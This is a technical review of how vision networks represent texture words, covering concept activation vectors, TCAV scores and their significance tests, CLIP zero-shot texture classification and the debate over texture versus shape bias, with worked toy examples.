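In the hardest standard test of texture words, a classifier must choose one of DTD's 47 words for each image, and guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Cimpoi and colleagues ran this test in 2016 on several kinds of image description. The best hand-made description was SIFT, which summarises the directions of brightness changes in a small patch of the image as 128 numbers. They sorted the patches into 4,096 typical kinds, counted how often each kind occurred in an image, and trained one SVM per word on the counts. The SVMs reached 52.3% accuracy,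 compared with 44.0% for the best filters designed specifically for textures.

They then replaced SIFT with activations from the last convolutional layer of VGG, a 19-layer network trained on ImageNet's object classes, and accuracy rose to 69.0%. Nobody had trained VGG on texture words, so an object classifier evidently carries a lot of information about them. The SIFT and VGG scores both come from SVMs that could draw curved boundaries. Linear SVMs, which are closer to a CAV, reached 45.2% with SIFT and 64.1% with VGG. Curved boundaries therefore helped VGG less than SIFT, as one would expect if the network already represented textures in a form that a linear classifier can separate. Other ways of summarising the patches raised the scores further, to 58.6% for SIFT and 75.5% for VGG and SIFT combined.

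Accuracy varied widely between words. It was nearly perfect for "chequered", "waffled", "knitted" and "paisley", which name regular, mostly man-made patterns, and far worse for "blotchy", "smeared" and "stained", which name irregular marks. The low scores are also partly due to English words that overlap in meaning, since the test counts "stained" as completely wrong for an image labelled with its near-synonym "smeared".

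In more recent work on CAVs, the classifier usually has the much easier task of separating images of one texture word from random photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained on 60 texture images from Broden and 60 random ImageNet photographs, then tested on held-out images. In the last layer before classification, average accuracy ranged from 85% to 98% across the eight networks, compared with 50% for guessing.

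These scores are not comparable with the 69.0%, though they are much higher, because they come from a different kind of test. Suppose a "striped" classifier is right for 95% of striped images and 95% of other images. Given 4,700 images, of which 100 are striped, it would find 95 of the striped images and wrongly label 230 others "striped", so only 29% of the images it labels "striped" would be striped. Even 29% is optimistic if the other images are lined, banded and zigzagged textures, because the 95% came from a test against ordinary photographs.

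Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and ranked the concepts by how early and how accurately classifiers could detect them during training. "Lined" stayed near the top in all four of the network's blocks of layers. "Wave", which is in their set of patterns but not among DTD's 47 words, ranked first in the earliest block and 32nd in the last. A word's rank can therefore depend heavily on which block is tested.

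De Paolis and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers for DTD's words on an early, a middle and a deep layer of four models. One was VGG-19, a convolutional network. The others were transformers: CLIP, trained to match images with captions; DINOv2, trained on images without labels; and iGPT, trained to predict an image pixel by pixel. Accuracy was highest in the deepest layer they tested, except in iGPT, where it peaked in the middle layer. They attribute the iGPT result to the model's design, in which the middle layers compress the image and the later ones turn it back into pixels.

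De Paolis and colleagues then took classifiers trained on DTD's photographs and tested them on synthetic textures that three programs had generated from DTD's images. The classifiers failed, even though one of the programs preserves much of the original's colour and appearance. They conclude that a linear classifier can't capture the relation between the photographs and their synthetic versions. The relation clearly exists in some form in CLIP, because when two photographs are neighbours there, their synthetic versions tend to be neighbours too in two of the three synthetic sets.

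A simple shift could produce this result. If the synthetic versions of the two striped images in the toy example lay three lower on unit one, at (1, 2) and (2, 4), they would be as far apart as before. But they would score 5 and 10, both below the cut-off of 11.5, so the classifier would label neither striped. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers relied on things that synthesis destroys, such as recognisable objects. Either way, a classifier that works on photographs of a texture may not work on other images of it.

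### Testing with the word itself

All of these classifiers learn "striped" from photographs that people labeled with the word. CLIP allows a test that starts from the word itself. It has two networks: one turns an image into a vector, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. Its developers trained them on 400 million image-text pairs so that each image's vector would lie close to the vector of its own text.

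To classify textures, a researcher writes a phrase for each of the 47 words, such as "a photo of a striped pattern", and uses the text network to turn each phrase into a vector. Each image then gets the word whose phrase vector is most similar to the image's vector. This is called *zero-shot* classification because the researcher doesn't train anything on labelled examples of the textures.

This is still linear classification. Let **x** be the image's vector, and let **t**₁ and **t**₂ be the vectors for the "striped" and "dotted" phrases, all scaled to length one. The image gets the label "striped" rather than "dotted" if **x** · **t**₁ > **x** · **t**₂, or equivalently if **x** · (**t**₁ − **t**₂) > 0. So **t**₁ − **t**₂ works like a CAV, but it comes from how people use the words in captions rather than from a chosen set of photographs.

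*How well does CLIP understand texture?* (Wu and Maji, 2022) tested six versions of CLIP this way. Accuracy on DTD ranged from 40.7% for the smallest convolutional version to 53.3% for the largest transformer with its best phrase. The top score is about the same as that of the 2016 SIFT classifier, which was trained on labelled examples of every word. Newer image-text models may well do better.

The wording of the phrase made little difference on DTD. For one of the smaller transformers, five phrasings gave accuracies between 41.1% and 43.1%. Adding descriptions helped much more. Wu and Maji took the 20 phrases that people used most often to describe the images in each DTD class and put them all in the text. For "gauzy", these included "sheer", "transparent", "white" and "curtains". This raised the same transformer's accuracy from 41.1% to 54.8%.

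This suggests that CLIP has difficulty partly because of the words used. A caption writer might never call a curtain "gauzy", so the word alone gives the text network little information, whereas "sheer" and "see-through" lead to the right kind of image. But people wrote the descriptions while looking at DTD, so the descriptions also include whatever happens to be in its images. If many of DTD's gauzy images show white curtains, the phrase "white curtains" will raise the score even though it conveys little about gauziness.

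Wu and Maji also compared CLIP with a model that earlier researchers had trained specifically on people's descriptions of DTD images. CLIP did almost as well at ranking images for a given phrase, with a mean average precision (which is high when correct items rank near the top) of 12.7% against 13.5%. It did much worse at ranking 655 phrases for a given image, scoring 12.2% against 31.6%. The specialised model had an advantage on the second task because it had learned which phrases DTD's describers tended to use.

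CLIP did better than the specialised model on rare colours and on words for materials, such as "wood" and "marble", but worse on common pattern words, including "rough", "lined" and "grooved". The result for "lined" is odd because it was among the easiest concepts to read in Schmalwasser and colleagues' ResNet-50, though the comparison is loose because the networks and tests differ. One possible reason is that captions also use "lined" in other senses, such as a lined jacket or a tree-lined street, so the word's vector doesn't match the direction for parallel lines. A low zero-shot score may therefore mean that the word and the pattern are poorly connected, even if the image network represents the pattern well.

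The results differed on photographs of birds, where a texture covers only part of the image. For 17 colour and texture words, including "striped", CLIP's mean average precision in finding images was 50.1%, against 35.3% for the model trained on DTD. But CLIP focused on the main object. For "blue", it returned blue birds, while the DTD model also returned birds on blue water. CLIP will therefore probably miss some textures in the background.

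### Controls for easy success

A CAV can represent a texture only if its classifier is accurate, but a classifier can reach high accuracy in several ways without detecting the texture. For example, DTD's textures fill the frame, while a random ImageNet photograph usually shows an object against a background. A classifier could separate striped images from random photographs quite well by checking whether the image looks much the same everywhere. The same check would work for "dotted", "woven" and most of the other words. The scores of 85% to 98% may partly reflect this difference between the image sets, and using negative images that look more like the textures would make the test harder.

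#### Arbitrary labels

A classifier can also succeed on its training images when the labels mean nothing. In the toy example, there are three ways to divide the four images into two pairs. A straight line can separate the striped pair from the random pair, and it can also separate (4, 2) and (2, 1) from (5, 4) and (1, 3), which is a meaningless division. It can't separate (4, 2) and (1, 3) from (5, 4) and (2, 1), because the line segment joining the first pair crosses the one joining the second. With a third unit, a flat boundary could make any of the three divisions, unless the four points lay in one plane.

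The same holds for larger numbers. Finding weights that give 100 images any chosen scores means solving 100 equations, and a layer with 100,352 activations has 100,352 weights. A solution therefore always exists unless some images' vectors are linear combinations of the others. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained classifiers in ResNet-50 for 148 objects, using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. As this argument predicts, every classifier separated its training images perfectly. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images will produce a CAV.

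Testing the classifier on new images solves this problem. A classifier trained on shuffled labels should be right about half the time on images it wasn't trained on, and with 120 test images its score would rarely differ from 50% by more than ten points. Nobody seems to have published this control for texture words in a vision network, but a score of 85% on held-out images is too far above 50% to come from arbitrary labels.

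#### Untrained networks

A network with random weights still passes on information from the pixels, so stripes and dots produce different responses in it, and a linear classifier can sometimes detect the difference. Accuracy on held-out images therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything about the texture.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how much of this information can be read from a network before training. They used images in which many copies of a small letter form a large letter, and treated the large letter as the shape and the small ones as the texture. With 23 possible letters, guessing would be right 4.3% of the time. A linear classifier identified the texture with more than 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and with about 25% accuracy from an untrained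 ResNet-50. The small letters form a repeated local pattern, which is what many texture words describe, though they are very different from "woven" or "bumpy" textures.

In another set of images, which varied in colour, shape and texture, the classifiers identified colour perfectly from both untrained networks. Kim and colleagues use the accuracy of a CAV's classifier in each layer as a rough guide to where the network has learned a concept, and they found high accuracy for colours throughout the network. Since classifiers can identify colours just as well from an untrained network, high accuracy for a simple property doesn't show where any learning took place.

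Trained networks give scores similar to those of untrained networks. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports the accuracy of linear classifiers on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The classifiers identified the texture with 65.6% accuracy from the convolutional layers of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet, and with 80.9% accuracy from late in a trained ResNet-50. Subtracting the untrained scores from these would not show how much training added to either network, because the images and the textures were different. A fair test would run the same DTD images through the same network before and after training.

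Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the average accuracy of texture classifiers rose as their ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It jumped sharply when they cut the learning rate, as did the network's own accuracy. Training on objects therefore seems to make textures easier to read from the network, but the effect depends on the task. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to identify shapes, textures became harder to read than before training, though it was still possible.

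#### Training without the concept

As a more direct control, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained classifiers for a concept without any pictures of it. They first trained an ordinary classifier for an object such as "horse". Next they collected 50 images without horses that it wrongly labelled "horse", and used them as the positive images for a second classifier. Then they tested both on telling real horses from other images. Over 148 objects, the ordinary classifiers averaged 81% and those trained on the mislabelled images averaged 74%.

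The misclassified images presumably contained things that often accompany the object. For "car", the classifier's direction responded to roads and vegetation. For "building", it often responded to an upper corner of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor photograph. The two directions for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

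Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take the high similarity as evidence that ordinary classifiers rely heavily on such associations. The accuracy result is convincing, but the similarity is less so. The second classifier's positive images were selected using the first classifier, because they lay far along its direction. A classifier trained to separate those images from others will tend to find much the same direction, whatever that direction represents. Horses also indirectly influenced the second classifier, since the first had learned from them.

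Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with texture words. Backgrounds should cause less trouble in DTD's close-ups, but objects could cause similar trouble, such as the zebras among the "striped" images. Testing on held-out DTD images would not reveal that a "striped" classifier responded partly to fur, since those images can show zebras too.

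## Does the network use the texture when it decides?

Kim and colleagues tested whether a network uses the stripe information that a classifier can extract from it. They measured how the zebra score changes when the activations for a zebra photograph move slightly along the CAV for "striped". The score should rise if the network recognises zebras partly by their stripes.

### From a direction to a TCAV score

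Let **a** be a layer's activations for one photograph, and let g(**a**) be the zebra score that the remaining layers compute from them. The *directional derivative* is the rate at which this score changes as the activations start to move along the CAV **v**:

S = lim(ε→0) [g(**a** + ε**v**) − g(**a**)] / ε = ∇g(**a**) · **v**

The gradient ∇g(**a**) lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. Software computes it directly, so nobody has to take an actual step. The *TCAV score* (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of a class's photographs for which the derivative is positive:

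TCAV score = (zebra photographs with S > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

In the two-unit layer from the previous section, the difference of means gave (3, 1) as the direction for stripes. Suppose four zebra photographs have these gradients:

| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Product with (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.2, −0.3) | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |
| Second | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 |
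| Third | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Fourth | (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 |

Three of the four products are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Scaling the direction to length one would divide every product by 3.16 without changing its sign.

The TCAV score measures how often a step towards stripes raises the zebra score, not by how much. If the fourth gradient were (−10, 20), a step towards stripes would lower that photograph's zebra score a hundred times as fast, but the TCAV score would still be 0.75. A TCAV score of 1.0 can therefore mean that stripes raise every photograph's zebra score only slightly.

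The layer's distance from the output also matters. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, point out that if the rest of the network is linear, a step in a given direction changes a class score by the same amount for every image. The TCAV score is then either 0 or 1 (barring a derivative of exactly zero), even for a random direction. This applies to the last block of GoogLeNet, because only an average and a weighted sum separate it from the class scores. An extreme score there is much weaker evidence that the network uses the texture than the same score in an early layer.

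### Stripes against dots and zigzags

Kim and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged" on zebra photographs, using all the layers they studied in GoogLeNet and the last three blocks of Inception V3, a later network in the same family. "Striped" scored highest wherever the directions passed a significance test. Its influence already appeared in GoogLeNet's earlier layers. The influence of a person's race, a more abstract concept, on the class "ping-pong ball" instead grew towards the output.

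These scores came from *relative CAVs*, whose negative images show the other concepts in the comparison. The negatives for "striped" were the dotted and zigzagged photographs. Using such negatives makes the direction better at distinguishing similar textures, but it also changes what the score means.

Suppose dotted photographs average (4, 1) in the toy layer. The striped ones average (4.5, 3), so the direction from dots to stripes is (0.5, 2). Its products with the four gradients are −0.5, 0.25, −0.65 and 0.35, which gives a TCAV score of 0.5. The network and the zebra photographs have not changed, but the score has fallen from 0.75 because the striped photographs are now compared with dotted ones.

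The zebra result therefore comes from comparing three textures that the researchers chose. It is good evidence for the unsurprising claim that stripes matter more to GoogLeNet's zebra score than dots or zigzags do, but it doesn't show whether "lined" or "banded" would have scored just as high. Some of DTD's striped photographs show zebras, which may also have raised the score.

### When is a TCAV score significant?

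Even random photographs produce a CAV, so a TCAV score can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each CAV many times (typically 500, each with new negative images) and used a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differed from 0.5, the value expected if the concept had no consistent influence. They used a stricter threshold because they were testing more than one hypothesis. They discarded the high score for "dotted" in one layer of GoogLeNet because it failed this test.

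With 500 runs, though, a t-test can detect very small departures from 0.5. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error is 0.1/√500 ≈ 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors above 0.5, and the result would be highly significant even though the influence is negligible. The runs also use the same positive photographs, which makes their directions similar even if the concept is irrelevant to the class.

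Pfau and colleagues checked how often this causes false alarms. They tested texture directions in five layers of GoogLeNet on the class "great white shark", chosen because texture words should hardly matter for it. TCAV found a significant influence every time, as it did for colours and the class "apron".

They instead use a permutation test. They shuffle the labels on the concept images, train a direction on the shuffled labels, and repeat this up to 500 times. The real direction counts as significant only if few of the shuffled ones score as extremely. They also replace the derivative with the change in the network's output after a step of fixed size. Together, these changes cut the false alarms for sharks to 13%, and to none after a correction for multiple tests.

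Both changes seem to be necessary. The permutation test still gave 60% false alarms when applied to ordinary TCAV scores, and the fixed step with the old t-test gave 93%. These percentages probably come from only fifteen tests (three textures in five layers), and nobody knows for certain that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it identifies sharks. Even so, a positive result from a procedure that always gives one is not evidence that the network uses a texture. When Pfau and colleagues repeated the zebra comparison, every TCAV result was again significant, and they leave open whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras.

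### Captions, coloured bars and causes

To make TCAV scores easier to judge, Kim and colleagues set up a case where they roughly knew what a network relied on. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. In one version of the training set, the caption always matched the picture. In others, they replaced some captions with random words. They trained four networks, each with a different replacement rate, then tested them on photographs without captions. A network that had relied on the captions should do badly on this test.

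For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture a higher score than the caption. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score rose too. Fifty people looked at saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output, for two of these networks. They correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

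This result supports TCAV, but in an easy case, because a caption and the rest of a photograph occupy different pixels and have little in common. Stripes and zigzags are harder to separate because they share edges, contrast and repetition.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, describe a case in which TCAV goes wrong. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change the prediction. The TCAV score for colour was still 1.0, probably because the direction for "green" also encoded "vertical".

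What Goyal and colleagues want to measure instead is the *causal concept effect*:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the network's output for image I, E is the average over images, and "do" means setting the concept C to present or absent while keeping everything else in the image the same. This is simple for the bars, because a program draws them. For zebras, it would require an image of the same animal in the same pose and light without its stripes. Goyal and colleagues used an image-generating model for such cases, and they acknowledge that the model can confuse concepts too.

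*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) calls the TCAV score associative and the CaCE causal. The first label is slightly misleading, because the derivative behind the TCAV score does describe a causal effect. If someone moved the activations a tiny distance along **v**, the class score would change at the rate S. The link between **v** and the word "striped" is associative. The derivative can't show that **v** represents stripes and nothing else, or that painting stripes on an animal would move the activations along **v**.

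The derivative also can't show what would happen after a large change, because it measures only sensitivity to small ones. Suppose the zebra score rises with the amount of striping and then levels off. For a boldly striped zebra, the derivative would be zero, even though erasing the stripes would lower the score a lot.

### Do networks prefer texture to shape?

Other research changes the images instead of the activations. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of sixteen categories.

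Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, while 77.9% of ResNet-50's and 68.8% of GoogLeNet's matched the texture. Different training reversed ResNet-50's preference without changing the network's design. After Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, it matched the shape in 81% of cases.

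The result fitted other evidence that networks can classify many images from small patches alone. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Many researchers came to describe convolutional networks as texture-biased.

#### Both kinds of information are inside

A network that favours shape or texture in its final answer may still represent the other. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, looked for both in the activations. They repainted photographs with five random images from DTD, then compared activations within pairs of images that shared either shape or texture, but not both. If a unit's activations for the two images in texture-sharing pairs were strongly correlated, they took this as evidence that the unit carries texture information.

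From these correlations, they estimated that 692 of the 2,048 dimensions in ResNet-50's last stage encode texture, 349 encode shape, and the rest encode other things. Training on the repainted photographs of Geirhos and colleagues changed the estimates to 477 for texture and 536 for shape. The absolute numbers depend on the formula that turns correlations into shares, so the comparisons between networks are more reliable. These comparisons suggest that both networks encode shape and texture, but in different proportions.

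#### The re-tests

Several groups have since found problems with the conflicting images. Burgert and colleagues point out that the "texture" often included colour and pieces of an object's outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture without changing the shapes raised networks' shape scores about as much as training on repainted images did.

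Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had people identify the cues in the conflicting images. Agreement, on a scale where zero is chance and one is perfect, was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. They also object that the test limits a network's answers to sixteen categories. When they considered all of ImageNet's classes, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so about three-quarters of the answers were neither. With the sixteen categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. By these averages, texture accounts for 84% of the answers that matched either cue when all the classes are considered, and 60% with the sixteen categories.

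Burgert and colleagues damage one kind of cue at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and record how much of its original accuracy a network keeps. They reduce texture by smoothing the image with a filter that preserves strong edges. They disrupt shape by cutting the image into squares and shuffling them, using a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape.

| | Texture smoothed | Local shape shuffled | Overall shape shuffled | Colour removed |
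|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% | 97% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% | 83% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% | 94% | 95% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. The first conclusion is less certain than it looks from the results, because the experiment removed shape more thoroughly than texture. By their own measures, shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid left 18% of the shape, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one they used left 52% of the texture. A ResNet-50 might lose much more than a fifth of its accuracy if texture were removed as thoroughly as shape.

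How much a network relies on texture also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained networks on aerial and satellite photographs and found that smoothing the texture reduced their accuracy a lot, presumably because fields and housing look like textures from above.

Kim, Lee and colleagues built a new test from ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as "hourglass", and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as "brain coral". Each image shows only one cue. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the correct label's place in the network's ranking of all the classes. Its texture preference is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of its texture and shape sensitivities, so 0.5 means it is equally sensitive to both. The same ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one.

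The new test measures which cues a network can recognise on their own, so unlike the old test, it doesn't show which cue the network follows when two conflict in one image. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used conflicting images based on a small version of ImageNet and still found that standard networks mostly follow texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shift towards shape. The result can also depend on the task. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), classifiers that used transformers' activations to separate objects from their backgrounds worked just as well for several models when the textures were random.

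Convolutional networks use both texture and shape, and the balance depends on their training, the images and how researchers measure it. The claim that these networks simply prefer texture now looks too strong.

#### Texture in general and texture words

None of these experiments shows that a network relies on the textures that people name. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and their texture images include elephant skin and many bottles side by side. A network could rely on texture for every decision and still have no representation that corresponds to "wrinkled", because it could recognise elephant skin from a combination of fine creases, grey tones and contrast that matches no English word.

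Conversely, a network that depended entirely on stripes might show little reliance on "texture" in Burgert and colleagues' test, and lose accuracy when they shuffled "local shape". Zebra stripes are wide, have strong edges and follow the curves of the body, so they would probably survive a filter that removes fine detail and preserves edges. Zebra also isn't one of the sixteen categories of Geirhos and colleagues. Altering the stripes themselves is a more direct test.

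### Adding and removing a texture

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) presents a method for finding small, realistic edits to a picture that change a classifier's answer. Adding some stripes was enough to change the answer from sorrel horse to zebra. To change it from cougar to cheetah, the method added spots and the cheetah's facial stripes. Changing it from zebra to sorrel sometimes involved a brown coat and a background that looked like a stable. These few examples were selected, but they are fairly direct evidence that stripes affect the zebra score and that the classifier also uses colour and setting.

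Inside the network, the usual way to remove a concept is to subtract the part of the activations that lies along its direction. If **v** has length one, the new activations are:

**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **v**)**v**

The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes this as eliminating the concept, but the subtraction can remove too much, as the toy layer shows. For the striped image at (4, 2), the formula subtracts (4.2, 1.4) and leaves (−0.2, 0.6). This point scores zero along (3, 1), while the two random photographs score 6 and 7, so it is much further from "striped" than any ordinary photograph without stripes. It also includes a negative activation, which is impossible in many layers. If the zebra score then fell sharply, the strange activations could be the cause instead of the missing stripes. Subtracting (2.25, 0.75) would be safer because it leaves (1.75, 1.25), which scores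 6.5, like a typical random photograph.

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, limit their changes for a similar reason. They trained CAVs for 170 concepts, including many from Broden, on the last layer before the class scores in a ResNet-18, and kept the 168 whose classifiers were at least 70% accurate. When a photograph is misclassified, their program searches for a small set of concepts to add or remove so that the label becomes correct. It may not add a concept that is already present, or add more of any concept than the strongest training example shows.

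In Abid and colleagues' main example, the network mistook a zebra for an African hunting dog. Adding the "striped" direction made "zebra" more probable, and so did removing the "polka dots" or "dog" direction. They take this to mean that the stripes in the photograph were too faint. But their program selects changes that correct the label, so the correction is weak evidence for that explanation. In this layer, adding any direction that points partly the same way as the network's weights for "zebra" raises the zebra score. The example shows that the "striped" direction does this, which is roughly what a TCAV score shows.

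Comparisons with other directions would make such results more convincing. *Does AI See like Art Historians?* (2026) studies how vision-language models recognise artistic styles. It subtracts a concept's direction from the activations, measures how the probability of each style changes, and compares this with the effect of ten random directions of the same size. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) removes the two concepts that its method ranks highest for a pair of classes, and compares the effect with that of a random ranking over 202 pairs. For stripes, the most informative comparison would be with equally large steps along "zigzagged", "lined" and "dotted", but nobody seems to have published that experiment for zebras.

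Pfau and colleagues came closer to testing textures against a known answer. They added patterns to pictures of clothes, so that in the training set every T-shirt had spirals and the other clothes had other patterns. They trained a network on these pictures, then blended 10% of a zigzag pattern into the spirals on T-shirts and measured how much the network's output changed. They then checked whether a step of fixed size along the zigzag direction could predict which pictures' outputs would change most.

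Given two pictures, the step put them in the right order 64% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The derivative did so 53% of the time. This comparison is partly unfair to TCAV, which uses the derivative, because Kim and colleagues designed it for whole classes, not single images. For image contrast in medical scans, the step was right 92% of the time. It did worse on texture, and Pfau and colleagues found that changing the texture moved different pictures' activations in different directions, so no single direction described the change well.

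Removing units instead of directions gives an even less specific result. Islam and colleagues switched off the 300 units in ResNet-50 that carried the most texture information, then measured how well a small added network could still outline and label objects from the remaining activations. Its average IoU (the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by their combined area) fell from 50.9% to 37.6%. Switching off 300 shape units lowered it to 38.0%, and switching off 300 units from neither group lowered it to 40.0%, so most of the drop came from losing 300 units of any kind. The experiment also measured the added network's output, not ResNet-50's own classifications.

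An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on pairs of images with and without a cue, such as the water behind a bird. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the image without the cue. In early layers, this reproduced much of the effect of removing the cue from the image. In later layers it did not, because the cue's influence had spread to other positions. They studied backgrounds and accompanying objects, not textures, but stripes could well behave the same way. If the score did not change when the stripes were erased only at the zebra's position in a late layer, the network might still have relied on them earlier.

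## Do different example images give the same direction?

A concept activation vector comes from two sets of photographs, and a researcher can change either set. In the two-unit layer, the striped photographs at (4, 2) and (5, 4) and the random ones at (1, 3) and (2, 1) gave the direction (3, 1). Suppose she replaces the random photographs with two dotted ones, at (4, 0) and (5, 1). The striped photographs still average (4.5, 3) and the dotted ones average (4.5, 0.5), so the difference is (0, 2.5), or (0, 1) at length one. This direction is about 72 degrees from (3, 1) and has no component along unit one.

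Only two of the four zebra gradients have a positive dot product with (0, 1), so the TCAV score falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The dotted photographs in the previous section lowered the score by the same amount, and their direction, (0.5, 2), is only 14 degrees from (0, 1).

Both directions are valid, but each must be interpreted relative to the photographs that the striped ones were compared with. Unit one responds strongly to both stripes and dots, so it helps to separate patterned photographs from random ones but not stripes from dots. The classifier trained against random photographs has a cut-off of 11.5, so it would label both dotted photographs, which score 12 and 16, "striped". The classifier trained against dots has a cut-off of 1.75 and would label the random photograph at (1, 3) "striped". *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) considers only vectors built from two distinct concepts, and treats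 them as representing the relationship between the two.

### Noise and a changed question

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat a CAV as a random vector, because the photographs behind it are a sample from a larger supply. For the difference of means, they derive its expected value and its covariance, which describes how it varies from sample to sample:

E[**v**] = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋

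Cov(**v**) = Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

Here **μ**₊ and **μ**₋ are the average activations over the full populations of positive and negative images, Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how much the activations of single images vary around those averages, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of images in the sample. Adding images shrinks the covariance towards zero but does not change the expected direction. Replacing random photographs with dotted ones changes **μ**₋, so the two directions would still differ even with a million photographs of each kind.

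In practice, researchers see only the total disagreement. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept's consistency as the average cosine similarity between CAVs from repeated runs, then multiplies it by a measure of the classifier's accuracy to get a stability score. The paper reports that condensing a layer's activations into fewer numbers before training the CAVs can make them more stable.

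A low cosine can come from noise alone. Let L be the distance between the two averages, and let T be the variance of single images summed over all units, equal for both sets. In a layer with many units, the random errors in two independently trained CAVs are almost perpendicular, so with n images in each set the cosine is roughly

cos ≈ L² / (L² + 2T/n)

If T is 25 times L², two CAVs computed from 50 images per set have a cosine of about 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees. With 500 images per set, the cosine rises to about 0.91.

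The same reasoning can also show whether CAVs differ because of noise or because their example images define different classification tasks. Suppose a researcher has two collections of striped photographs, each with its own negatives, and trains a separate CAV on each half of each collection. The two CAVs have a cosine of 0.5 in the first collection and 0.8 in the second, while CAVs from different collections have a cosine of 0.3. She can then estimate the cosine between collections without noise as 0.3 / √(0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.47. If the collections' CAVs differed only because of noise, this estimate would be close to one.

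### New random photographs each time

The usual check for stability keeps the concept images and redraws the random ones. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analyse this case by fixing the concept images and letting the number of random images, N, grow without limit, because labelled concept images are scarce and random ones are plentiful. Their main proof concerns logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It assumes, among other things, that some random images lie beyond the average concept image in every direction in activation space. For large N, the weights then follow a bell-shaped distribution around a fixed limit, and their total variance falls in proportion to 1/N, so using ten times as many random images reduces the typical error to about a third.

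They tested this on "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged" in a ResNet-50, with 10 to 290 random images per CAV. The results fit the theory only loosely. For one block of layers, they fitted the curve 7.71/N + 0.0999, which falls from 0.87 at 10 images to 0.13 at 290. A pure 1/N law has no constant, but here the constant makes up about four-fifths of the total at 290 images. They also report that the variance at first rose with more images and began to fall only after about 200, which doesn't match a steadily falling curve.

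Wenkmann and Garreau note that their theory covers only large N, and they don't explain the early rise. It may occur because they measured the variance of the weights without scaling them to length one. In their formula, the penalty stays the same while the data grow, so it shrinks the weights less and less. A longer weight vector varies more even if its direction is no less stable.

Even if the 1/N law held perfectly, the CAV would converge on the direction for those particular concept images, because the Σ₊/n₊ term in the difference-of-means formula does not shrink when only the number of negatives grows. In the earlier example (T = 25L², 50 images per set), two CAVs have a cosine of about 0.75 if they share their positive images and 0.5 if both sets are new. Kim and colleagues' 500 runs per concept therefore make a direction look more stable than it would be with a new set of striped photographs.

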